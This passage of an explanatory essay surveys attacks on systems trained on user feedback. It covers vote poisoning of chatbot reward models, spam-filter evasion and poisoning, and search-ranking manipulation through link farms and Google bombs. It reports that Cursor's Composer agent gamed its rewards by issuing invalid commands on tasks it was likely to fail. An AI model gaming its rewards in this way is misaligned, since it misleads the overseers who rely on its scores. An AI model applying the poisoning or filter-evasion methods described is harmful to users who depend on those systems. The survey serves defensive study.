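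Other features of Meta's system would help an attacker. Users leave so few hearts that someone who puts one on every reply counts as much as a thousand ordinary users who each send the same number of messages. Han and colleagues also did no major filtering. They noticed that the reward model penalized proper refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Removing these adversarial examples from its training data helped only slightly, so they kept them and relied on the safety score to compensate. A safety score might catch dangerous instructions, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a false claim about the stock market.

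Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is closer to the case where the attack worked best. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, each trained on rewards derived from billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions and tested for regressions. It also reports that Composer learned to game those rewards. Cursor used to discard examples containing invalid commands, so Composer began issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. The paper doesn't discuss users who game the rewards on purpose. Cursor's regression tests would probably catch an attack that made Composer worse at programming in general, but they might miss one like the `verify=False` attack.

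A hostile user could probably change a narrow behavior in a system that trains heavily on votes and filters them lightly. Hillel and colleagues showed that this works on a small model, but it is unknown how many votes it would take to do the same to a commercial chatbot.

### Deciding whose votes to trust

Meta's researchers worked on this problem before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 the company let the public talk to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to improve from its conversations. Paid raters judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked how a system could learn from the "helpers" while ignoring the "trolls".

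They tested this on a small model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, trained on 200 messages labelled by about 20 simulated users. The model misclassified 4% of new messages when every user was a helper and 31% when half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The best filter trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with the labels in the rest. It dropped users who disagreed with the predictions too often, then dropped individual suspicious labels from everyone else. This cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for filtering labels without considering who gave them. Removing every wrong label, which is possible only in an experiment, cut it to 8%.

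The filters failed against "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all safe. Without filtering, the error rate was 21%. No method lowered it, and most raised it, to as much as 38%. Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, and again found that a user's other messages helped to identify the trolls. But they didn't retrain the chatbot, and they left open whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training.

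Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that users don't divide neatly into helpers and trolls. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that, in real conversations, the prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026) describes users who complain about a correct refusal. Neither group was trying to corrupt the model, but training on their reactions would still teach it to answer requests it should refuse. In *WildReward*'s sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

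Polite users can do even more damage. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased simulated users. In a customer-service test where the customer couldn't see whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. In 97 two-week runs of a shopping task, models that learned from more failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81). Shoppers in that task knew what they had bought, but people who ask a chatbot a factual question often can't tell whether the answer is right, so an honest thumbs-up may mean only that it sounded right.

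One remedy is to correct votes statistically. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to estimate two error rates for each reply $x$: the chance $\mu(x)$ that a good reply gets a dislike, and the chance $\nu(x)$ that a bad one gets a like. They then replace the vote $r$, which is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, with

$$\hat r^*(x) = \frac{r - \hat\nu(x)}{1 - \hat\mu(x) - \hat\nu(x)}$$

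where the hats mark estimates. If 10% of good replies get a dislike and 30% of bad ones get a like, a like counts as about 1.17 and a dislike as −0.5. Over many votes, good replies then average 1 and bad ones 0. Pan and colleagues report that this works better than methods that assume the same error rate everywhere.

The proof requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, which is reasonable when most voters are honest. An attacker who casts nearly all the votes about wags, liking every false answer and disliking every true one, pushes both rates towards 1. The trusted labels are also unlikely to cover wags.

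*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes learning how much to trust each voter and reversing the votes of those who are reliably wrong. The method fails if hostile voters outnumber honest ones. Someone with many accounts could arrange this for an obscure subject, much as spammers report their own mail as "not spam". The method can also reverse the votes of people who simply hold a minority view.

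A different approach limits what each piece of feedback can change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits users' written comments into parts. Corrections change the model's default behaviour if any valid answer would have to satisfy them, optional preferences apply only where they fit, and ambiguous or unrelated remarks have no effect. The method needs written comments, so it can't sort a thumbs-up alone. The model also does the sorting itself, so a false correction could change its default behaviour if it classifies the correction as valid.

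It is hard to tell which of these defences companies use. Meta published its weights and said it filtered very little. OpenAI's post-mortems confirm that it trained on votes, but they don't give the number of votes, their weight in training or any limit on how much one account can contribute.

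## Spam filters evaded and mistrained

Email providers were training spam filters on users' clicks long before chatbots had thumbs-up buttons. Spammers have attacked those filters for more than twenty years, by wording their mail to get past them and by corrupting what they learn. Most of these attacks require only the ability to send email, and the rest require only an ordinary account. Researchers have repeated the attacks on working filters with real mail, so the evidence is much firmer than for Tay.

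### How a word-based filter decides

The classic statistical filter keeps a weight for every word it has processed. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and negative if it is less common. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold.

In naive Bayes, long the most popular method, the weights come from counting:

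$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The first term depends on the proportion of mail that is spam. Each of the others compares how often the word $w_i$ appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another, which is false but lets the filter add up the terms. Suppose "refinance" appears in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. The word adds the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, to the score. If "Thursday" appears in 3% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail, it subtracts about 0.3.

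In what researchers call a good-word attack, a spammer adds harmless words to a message to lower its total score and leaves the sales pitch unchanged. If a filter blocks any message scoring 0 or more, a spam message that scores +6 needs 21 added words worth −0.3 each to get through, because 20 would bring the score only to 0.

### Finding the good words

Spammers don't normally know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much that matters, using messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They trained two filters on 500,000 of these messages, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy, which sets all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. They adjusted both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to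 users' labelling mistakes. With this setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. Lowd and Meek then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

In a passive attack, the spammer can't test the filter and has to guess which words will get spam through. Random dictionary words backfired because spam already contained so many random words that they had become a sign of spam. Words common in everyday English helped, but it took between about 850 and 2,100 of them. The best guesses were words much more common in ordinary English than in spam. When these came from 1987 Reuters news stories, the spammer needed only 112 against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. When they came from 1992 postings on Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, the spammer needed 257 against naive Bayes and 149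 against maximum entropy. The figures of 112 and 149 are a little generous to the spammer, who wouldn't know which list to use without testing.

In an active attack, the spammer has an account behind the filter and can see which test messages arrive. The spammer starts with one message that passes and one that doesn't, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it, which produces a message that only just counts as spam. The spammer then tests every word in the dictionary by adding them to this message one at a time, and any word that gets the message through is a good word. A slower version finds the strongest good words by checking which of them can outweigh particular spammy ones.

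| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 (none) | 149 (none) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat once the spammer could test it. Adding the word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail could move a typical blocked message's score 63% of the way to the level needed to reach the inbox, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to rely less on any one word, which forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but naive Bayes was still harder to fool.

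Sending almost 70,000 test messages is worthwhile mainly against big email providers. Lowd and Meek think even 100,000 would be reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million emails past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

One spammer refined the trick by hiding the good words from the reader. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, describes how the spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy when an email contained the same attachment several times. The spammer put the names of many reputable websites in an invisible first copy, which the filter still processed.

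Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. An attack with a list of 1,000 good words cut the amount of spam blocked by the naive Bayes filter by 63% or 87%, depending on how the spammer had chosen the list, and the amount blocked by the maximum entropy filter by more than 99%. After Lowd and Meek retrained each filter with 5,000 extra messages, in which the spam contained the added words, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer in this experiment couldn't look for a new list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

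They were sceptical of the alternatives. A filter could look for strings of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the good words in ordinary paragraphs copied from the web or have a language model write sentences around them. A filter could also give random wrong answers to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer would send more tests and average the results, and the provider's users would suffer from the extra mistakes.

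### Filter and spammer as a game

Retraining a filter may only prompt the spammer to look for new words, so it makes sense to plan for the spammer's reply in advance. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which each side responds to the other. In the simplest version, the spammer loses 1 unit for each added word and gains 20 for each message that gets through. The spammer looks for the fewest words that will disguise a message, and doesn't bother if it takes 20 or more.

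The filter's answer is to ask, of every harmless-looking message, whether it might be spam in disguise. Write $A(x)$ for what the spammer sends in place of an original spam message $x$. The chance that a piece of spam arrives looking like $x'$ is then

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

This adds up the chances of all the originals that the spammer would have turned into $x'$, including $x'$ itself if it needed no disguise. The filter uses this sum in place of the ordinary chance of seeing $x'$ as spam. A message with just enough good words to fall below the threshold now looks suspicious, because a disguised message would look the same.

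Dalvi and colleagues compared ordinary naive Bayes with a filter designed to counter attacks by spammers, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when nobody was attacking it, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The filter designed to counter the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, that filter missed 164 spam messages and ordinary naive Bayes missed 408.

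The results are so good partly because the filter is given exact information about what the spammer can do, what it costs and what the spammer believes about the filter. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic, which is a reasonable criticism because a real spammer's budget isn't public, and the spammer may realize that the filter has changed.

In a repeated version of the game, Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, with the spammer modelling each new filter as naive Bayes. When the spammer's tactic was adding words, the game never reached a stable outcome. The spammer filled messages with the words that counted most strongly as good. The next filter, trained on spam containing those words, no longer counted them as good, so the spammer dropped them. Once they stopped appearing in spam, the following filter counted them as good again, and the spammer went back to using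 them. A filter that learns only from the latest mail can thus become vulnerable again to a trick that an earlier version had learned to resist.

Both experiments attacked forms of naive Bayes or close relatives, and the same attacks may not work on another filter. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took a short advertisement for spyware removal that two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both caught easily. They made 1,000 variants of it, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes passed 943 of them as legitimate and classed the rest as unsure. Even after they trained it on the original advertisement, it passed 735. CRM114 caught every variant, and the added words tended to raise its spam score. Wittel and Wu suspect that it associated some sequences of the added words with spam, but they didn't test this. They also used only one advertisement, so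 added common words might have got other spam past CRM114.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how someone who can only send email could change the filter itself, which good words do not do. They studied SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times, and assumed that an organization regularly retrains it on the mail its staff receive.

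SpamBayes starts by giving each word $w$ a spam score between 0 and 1:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate training messages that do. SpamBayes then combines the scores of the most indicative words into a score for the message. By default, it labels messages scoring above 0.9 as spam, those scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, and the rest as "unsure".

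The attacker sends messages that contain a whole dictionary. The organization correctly labels them as spam and trains on them, and the damage follows from that correct label. Suppose the training mail has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "agenda" appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam ones. Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. Add 101 dictionary messages to the spam and "agenda" is now in 106 of 5,101, which raises its score to 0.68. The same happens to thousands of other words that used to mark a message as legitimate. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, but this would barely change the example.)

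Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages by adding 101 attack messages to its training mail, about 1% of the total. The attack messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, which worked better than an English dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings. Such an attack is meant to make the filter so annoying that people switch it off and see all the spam.

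The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. A provider that checked message length would notice them, although Nelson and colleagues think an attacker could adapt to such checks.

They also tried a focused attack, which aims to hide one particular message. In their example, a contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam full of the names of the rival's company, products and employees, so the filter learns to associate those names with spam and puts the bid in the spam folder. In tests with 20 target messages and 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words in a target was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The victim might not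 find out, since few people search their spam folders for a bid they don't know about.

One of the two defences trains small trial filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if it causes too many mistakes on other mail. In a small experiment, it caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the focused attack, because a message aimed at next week's bid doesn't noticeably worsen the filtering of mail that has already arrived.

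The other defence moves the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so in principle a higher cut-off can still separate them. This stopped SpamBayes from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but the filter labelled nearly all the actual spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail, so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

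### Spam reported as "not spam"

Nelson and colleagues didn't allow their attacker to get a message labelled as legitimate, but they noted that this ability would make stronger attacks possible. Anyone with a webmail account can try to get a message labelled that way by opening the spam folder and clicking "Not spam".

At Gmail those clicks soon affect filtering. Google keeps a running reputation for each sender, based on its automatic classification and on users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks, and sends mail from senders with very low reputations straight to spam (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, *The War Against Spam*, 2007). The paper also reports that many users rarely check the spam folder for mistakes. Honest "Not Spam" clicks are therefore scarce, like hearts on Meta's chatbot, so a spammer's clicks have more influence.

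Bursztein reports that the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw "at least four malicious large-scale attempts". He had direct knowledge of Gmail's defences, so there is little reason to doubt that the campaigns happened, but he doesn't give the number of reports or accounts or say whether any of the campaigns got more spam delivered. The US standards institute's taxonomy lists Gmail among its real cases of poisoning, but Bursztein's evidence shows only attempts.

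He recommends three precautions but doesn't say which of them Google used against these campaigns. A provider should limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. It should compare each new version of the filter with the old one on the same mail before switching over. It should also keep a fixed test set of known attacks and normal messages that every new version has to classify correctly. This test set would also help against the forgetting that Dalvi and colleagues observed.

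Better evidence of scale comes from a few years earlier. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the computers sending it keep sending for longer. Their method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. This was only partly ordinary use, because users are allowed to click the button but not to take over someone else's account to do it. The spammers could have opened their own accounts instead. Taylor and colleagues say other spammers opened thousands, paying people to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

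### Filters in 2025 and 2026

By 2018 Gmail was using a deep-learning classifier alongside an older linear one, which still summed weights (Bursztein, 2018, *Why AI is the key to robust anti-abuse defenses*). The newer classifier extended the filter's coverage by 3.5%, mostly by catching advanced spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) that the rest of the filter had missed.

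Current filters do very well on ordinary spam. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, September 2026) gives results for ten commercial filters and a free one. Bitdefender's product caught 99.994% of the spam and about 99.97% of the phishing messages without blocking any legitimate mail. The field may be weaker than the published results suggest, because the vendors of half the products tested chose to keep their results private.

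Changing the letters in a word is an old way to evade spam filters that still gets attention. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin one to a person, but a filter that works with whole words treats a word containing it as new and gives it no weight. Look-alike letters therefore remove the evidence against a message, whereas good words offset it. *Visual Spoofing in content based spam detection* (2020) shows a message that a spam filter caught in Latin letters and missed after a few Cyrillic substitutions. Substituting letters throughout can backfire. In tests where every message was altered this way, the classifiers marked most legitimate messages as spam, perhaps because the good words had disappeared too. After training on altered mail, they identified most messages correctly again.

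Spam filters that use deep learning can also be evaded. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites an earlier attack, DeepWordBug, which made small changes to characters and cut a classifier's accuracy on one well-known set of emails from 99% to 40%. But hardly any legitimate message contains "vi@gra" or an English word with one Cyrillic letter, so a filter that has learned to look for such changes can use them to identify spam.

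Spam written by language models gives filters fewer signs to detect. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models had written at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. Hao told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers mainly wanted to evade filters and avoid grammar and spelling mistakes. A language model can also reword one advertisement thousands of times, which makes it harder for a filter to learn from the copies it has seen.

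It is less clear how much this helps spammers in practice. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites experiments in which Gmail's filter, the free filter SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint caught substantially fewer messages after a language model reworded them. Providers can use language models too, and the same paper cites several that match or beat specially trained classifiers at spotting spam and phishing. But replacing the old filters with language models might only change which tricks work. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes the models' resistance to deliberate attack as understudied.

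Some of the email that gets past filters today hardly relies on its wording. Răileanu and Luca describe a German payment reminder from August 2026 that got past many filters. It read like a routine business email, had no attachment and came from a domain that passed standard sender checks. Its link led to a page that examined the visitor's browser before redirecting them, so an automated scanner could easily miss the final destination.

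### Why an exploitable filter is still useful

Spammers have never stopped finding ways past filters, yet Taylor and colleagues called spam filtering "a success story of real-world machine learning" while admitting that some spam still reached their own inboxes. Filtering can succeed despite these misses because one missed advertisement does little harm. If someone gets 100 spam messages a day and the filter misses 1 in 1,000, they see one every ten days. If a new trick makes misses ten times as common, they see one a day, which is irritating but far better than 100. A filter's value to its users depends mostly on its average result, and a good-word attack that works on some messages for a few weeks barely changes that average.

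The economics of spam also work against the spammer. A spammer who used 60,000 test messages to find a list of good words has to send millions of advertisements with those words to recover the expense. Those advertisements give the provider plenty of examples to retrain on, so the more the spammer uses a trick, the sooner it stops working, which would not happen against a fixed model.

Large providers also avoid relying on a single test. A spammer who finds the right words for Gmail still needs a sender with a decent reputation and has to get past several classifiers at once. Providers can also slow the search for messages that get through by withholding feedback. Taylor and colleagues point out that sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked would help users find legitimate mail, but it would also show spammers how close they had come to evading the filter.

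Some spam gets through because the provider would rather miss it than block legitimate mail. Losing a job offer is much worse than seeing an advertisement, so Dalvi and colleagues weighted blocking a legitimate message 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as missing a spam one. As the weight rose, naive Bayes missed 94, 124 and 165 of the 481 spam messages, even though nobody was attacking it. A provider could block more spam by lowering the threshold, but its users would probably be worse off.

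This reasoning fails where a single message can do serious harm. The contractor hiding a rival's bid and someone trying to steal a bank password each need to succeed only once. Ramírez (2026) reports in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* that Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that Gmail stops 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If that rate applies to phishing alone, about 100,000 attempts still get through every day.

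## Web search rankings gamed with links

Spammers who can't get past a mail filter can try search engines instead, where people are already looking for something to buy. They do this by publishing web pages and links, which anyone can do. Google's search engine originally ranked pages with a formula its founders had written. Google added learned parts later, including RankBrain in 2015 and the classifiers that now look for spam. But these parts still rely on pages and links that outsiders supply, as the formula did.

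### A score made from other people's links

In 1998, Brin and Page presented Google as a remedy for junk search results in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They had seen a major search engine return, for the query "Bill Clinton", a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". Website owners could also fool search engines by adding text that visitors never saw. Google therefore considered the links to a page from other sites as well as the page's own words. A link counted as a recommendation, and it counted for more if it came from a page that many others linked to.

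The resulting score is called PageRank:

$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $PR(p)$ is the score of page $p$, $N$ is the number of pages on the web, and the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$. $L(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor $d$ lies between 0 and 1 and is usually 0.85. Brin and Page describe someone who clicks on links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score is the chance of finding this person there. (Their own version of the formula starts with $1-d$ rather than $(1-d)/N$, which multiplies every score by $N$ and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

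The first term gives every page a small score just for existing, and a spammer can create pages for almost nothing. In a link farm, many worthless pages pass their scores to one target. Suppose 100 pages link only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and no outside page links to any of them. Let $x$ be the target's score and $y$ the score of each farm page:

$$x = \frac{0.15}{N} + 0.85 \times 100y, \qquad y = \frac{0.15}{N} + 0.85 \times \frac{x}{100}$$

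Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$x = \frac{12.9}{N} + 0.7225x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{12.9}{0.2775N} \approx \frac{46.5}{N}$$

If every page on the web has at least one outgoing link, the scores add up to 1, so the average is $1/N$. The target therefore scores about 46 times the average, even though no one else's pages link to it.

The farm's 101 pages together have a score of $101/N$, no more than 101 average pages would have, but nearly half of it sits on the target. The target's links back to the farm pages raise its score by keeping the random clicker inside the farm. If the target linked only to outside pages that never led back, it would score only 12.9 times the average. Each page the spammer adds raises the target's score by 0.46 times the average, so a farm of 1,000 pages would bring it to about 460 times the average.

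A link farm wouldn't outrank a famous website, since PageRank is spread very unevenly and the most popular pages score far higher. Google also used the words on a page and in the links to it. But a farm could be enough to rank well in a search with little competition.

Brin and Page had already suggested a partial defense, which was to give the formula's first term only to one chosen page or group of pages. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system. An isolated link farm would then score zero, however large it was. TrustRank, which researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed in 2004, works this way, starting from reputable sites picked by hand. Spammers then need links from real websites, but some website owners will sell them.

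### "Miserable failure"

Pranksters found an easier way to manipulate rankings. Google treated the words of a link as a description of the page it pointed to. This often helped, because other people may describe a page better than its owner does, but it also let strangers choose the words a page would rank for.

Starting in 2003, bloggers and other website owners used the words "miserable failure" to link to George W. Bush's biography on the White House website. The biography rose to the top of Google's results for the phrase, although it didn't contain those words. People called this a Google bomb. In 2005 the biography also ranked first on Yahoo and Ask Jeeves and ninth on MSN, according to Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A “Prank” And Not Web’s Opinion, Says Google*.

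Google left the prank result in place until January 2007. Google (2007) explained that such pranks had been a low priority because they nearly always involved obscure phrases. Few relevant pages competed with the joke for a phrase like "talentless hack". Google counted fewer than a hundred well-known bombs. It changed its mind because more and more people took the results for Google's own opinion or thought its staff had arranged them.

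Google wrote an algorithm that analysed the pattern of links and replaced the target of a Googlebomb with articles about the prank, rather than removing the results by hand. On the day of the announcement, Slashdot's *Google Defuses Googlebombs* (2007) reported that "miserable failure" and similar searches no longer led to politicians. But in January 2009 a search for "failure" led to Barack Obama's biography, because the new White House website redirected visitors there from Bush's old page. Google had been running the algorithm only occasionally, and the result disappeared after Google ran it again.

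The exploit had worked for more than three years, mostly because Google didn't think it was worth fixing. Hardly anyone who searched for "miserable failure" wanted anything other than the page it had pushed to the top, so it did searchers very little harm.

### J.C. Penney

In February 2011 David Segal reported in the New York Times that the American department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other terms that shoppers use, including during the Christmas season. It outranked Samsonite's own website for "Samsonite carry on luggage".

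Segal asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist, to find out why. Pierce found 2,015 pages with phrases such as "casual dresses" or "evening dresses" that linked directly to the matching part of Penney's website. Many were on sites unrelated to clothes, and some of the sites looked abandoned. Whoever placed the links had exploited both weaknesses described above. The links raised the pages' scores, and Google used the links' wording to determine which searches the pages should rank for.

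When the Times showed Google the evidence, Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, confirmed that the links broke its rules. Google had caught Penney's site breaking them three times before, most recently the previous November, yet the site held its rankings over Christmas. This time Google's staff penalized it by hand. The site's average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 by 10 February. For the Samsonite search, it fell from first place to 71st within about two hours. The penalty lasted about 90 days, after which Penney regained much of its ranking.

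Penney denied authorizing the links or knowing about them, and it fired its search consultants. It also said that only 7% of its website's traffic came from unpaid search results, so the penalty may have harmed it fairly little. How much it earned from the scheme is unknown.

The case is well documented because an outsider traced the links, Google confirmed the violation, and the rankings collapsed when Google acted. But Google acted after a newspaper had investigated, so the case gives little indication of how many smaller companies were doing the same thing without attracting a reporter.

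### Ignoring a link or punishing its target

A search engine that finds a suspicious link can ignore it or lower the ranking of the site it points to. Google has done both. Its staff can also make the decision themselves and impose what Google calls a manual action, as they did with J.C. Penney.

In April 2012 Google introduced Penguin, an automatic system that demoted sites with manipulative links. In 2016 it changed Penguin to discount the bad links instead of demoting the site. A newer system, SpamBrain, learns from data to recognize spam. In December 2022 Google announced an update that used SpamBrain to detect sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on, and to cancel the links' effect. The update took 29 days to roll out, according to Google's public list of ranking changes.

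Google's current spam policies allow a site to sell links as advertising if the site labels them in the page's code to tell Google not to count them as recommendations. The policies forbid unlabelled paid links, excessive link exchanges, links that automated programs create, and forum comments that end in a linked phrase like "best pizza san diego".

Penalizing sites that buy links deters them better than ignoring the links does. If Google ignores a bought link, the buyer loses only the price of the link, which may be a few cents, and can try again. If Google penalizes the buyer as it did Penney, the buyer could lose nearly all its visitors from search. But anyone can link to any site, so a site can be penalized for links it never asked for. A company could buy the worst links it can find to a competitor's site in order to get it penalized. This resembles the dictionary attack on SpamBayes,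 in which the attacker gained by making the filter block legitimate mail.

Denials like Penney's are hard to check because Google usually can't see who paid for a link. A company that bought links will often blame someone else, and a company whose rival bought the links to hurt it will truthfully say the same thing.

There is some evidence that hostile links could once lower a site's ranking. In 2012 Tasty Placement, a marketing firm in Texas, pointed thousands of low-quality links at a pool-cleaning website that it controlled. It reported that the site then fell off the first page of Google's results for its main search phrase. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one site in a year when Google was changing how it treated bad links. Still, Google took the possibility seriously. It had once told site owners on its help pages that there was "almost nothing" a competitor could do to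 harm their ranking, but by 2012 it said only that it worked hard to prevent such harm. That October it introduced a tool that let owners ask it to disregard particular links to their sites.

The attack should be much harder when Google discounts bad links, because a link that counts for nothing can't hurt its target. It could still succeed if a reviewer mistook the rival's links for the victim's own and imposed a manual action. Hostile links probably worked on some sites around 2012, but that is a poor guide to how often they work now.

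### Borrowed reputations

Someone who can't easily fake a reputation for a website can buy or rent one. In March 2024, Google announced policies against two ways of doing this (Google, 2024). The first, expired domain abuse, means buying an abandoned web address and using it for something unrelated, such as putting casino pages on a former medical site. Old links still point to the address, so the new owner benefits from recommendations meant for the previous site. The second, site reputation abuse, means placing pages on a respected website so that they rank higher than they would on their own. For example, a newspaper might let an outside company run a section of casino reviews with little supervision.

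A third policy, against scaled content abuse, bans producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Google had already banned automatically generated pages of this kind, but it was no longer always clear how a page had been made. Google has since extended its spam policies to attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results.

The rule about site reputation soon caused a dispute over what counts as an exploit. Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links are a normal source of income, and that a manual action could remove them from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google called the investigation "misguided"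 and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim.

Google partly gave way the following summer. Since 30 August 2026, manual actions under this policy have not affected results for people searching in the EU, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. The penalty still applies elsewhere, and in those countries Google may still separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that casino reviews on a newspaper's website would eventually rank on their own merits. A Commission spokesman therefore overstated the change when he welcomed "the repeal of this policy", as quoted in Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*.

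In Europe, Google has moved from penalizing sections of a site that rely on the main site's reputation towards discounting that reputation when it ranks them. This does less harm to a publisher whom Google has misjudged, but it gives spammers more time, because Google doesn't automatically separate a section from the main site, and a separated section doesn't immediately lose the benefit of the main site's reputation.

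### How much spam is left

Google released four spam updates between March and September 2026. The first three took less than three days each, and Google allowed two weeks for the fourth. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, reports that the fourth did not target link spam and that Google wouldn't tell him what share of searches it affected. The December 2022 update is the only one since late 2021 that Google has named after link spam. Google can still act against link spam between updates, because its automated systems keep running. The number of updates doesn't measure how much spam they remove.

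Google said in April 2024 that its changes that spring had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. Outsiders can't easily check this figure, because it depends on what Google counts as low quality.

The best-known independent measurement is less encouraging, though it predates the 2024 policies. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the reviews in the results contained affiliate links, which pay the reviewer when a reader buys something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Pages with more affiliate links also tended to have simpler text. Results improved when a search engine changed its ranking to remove spam, but the improvement tended to fade as spammers adapted. Google's results still got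 somewhat better over the year.

Google objected that product reviews are a narrow sample, and spammers do have more to gain from someone choosing a vacuum cleaner than from someone looking up a date. Many honest reviewers also use affiliate links, so having one doesn't make a review spam. Bevendorff and colleagues found it increasingly hard to distinguish ordinary commercial pages from spam. They measured what was on the pages, not how the pages reached the top, so their figures can't separate the effect of bought links from that of writing pages to match what a search engine rewards.

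## AI answers steered by pages anyone can publish

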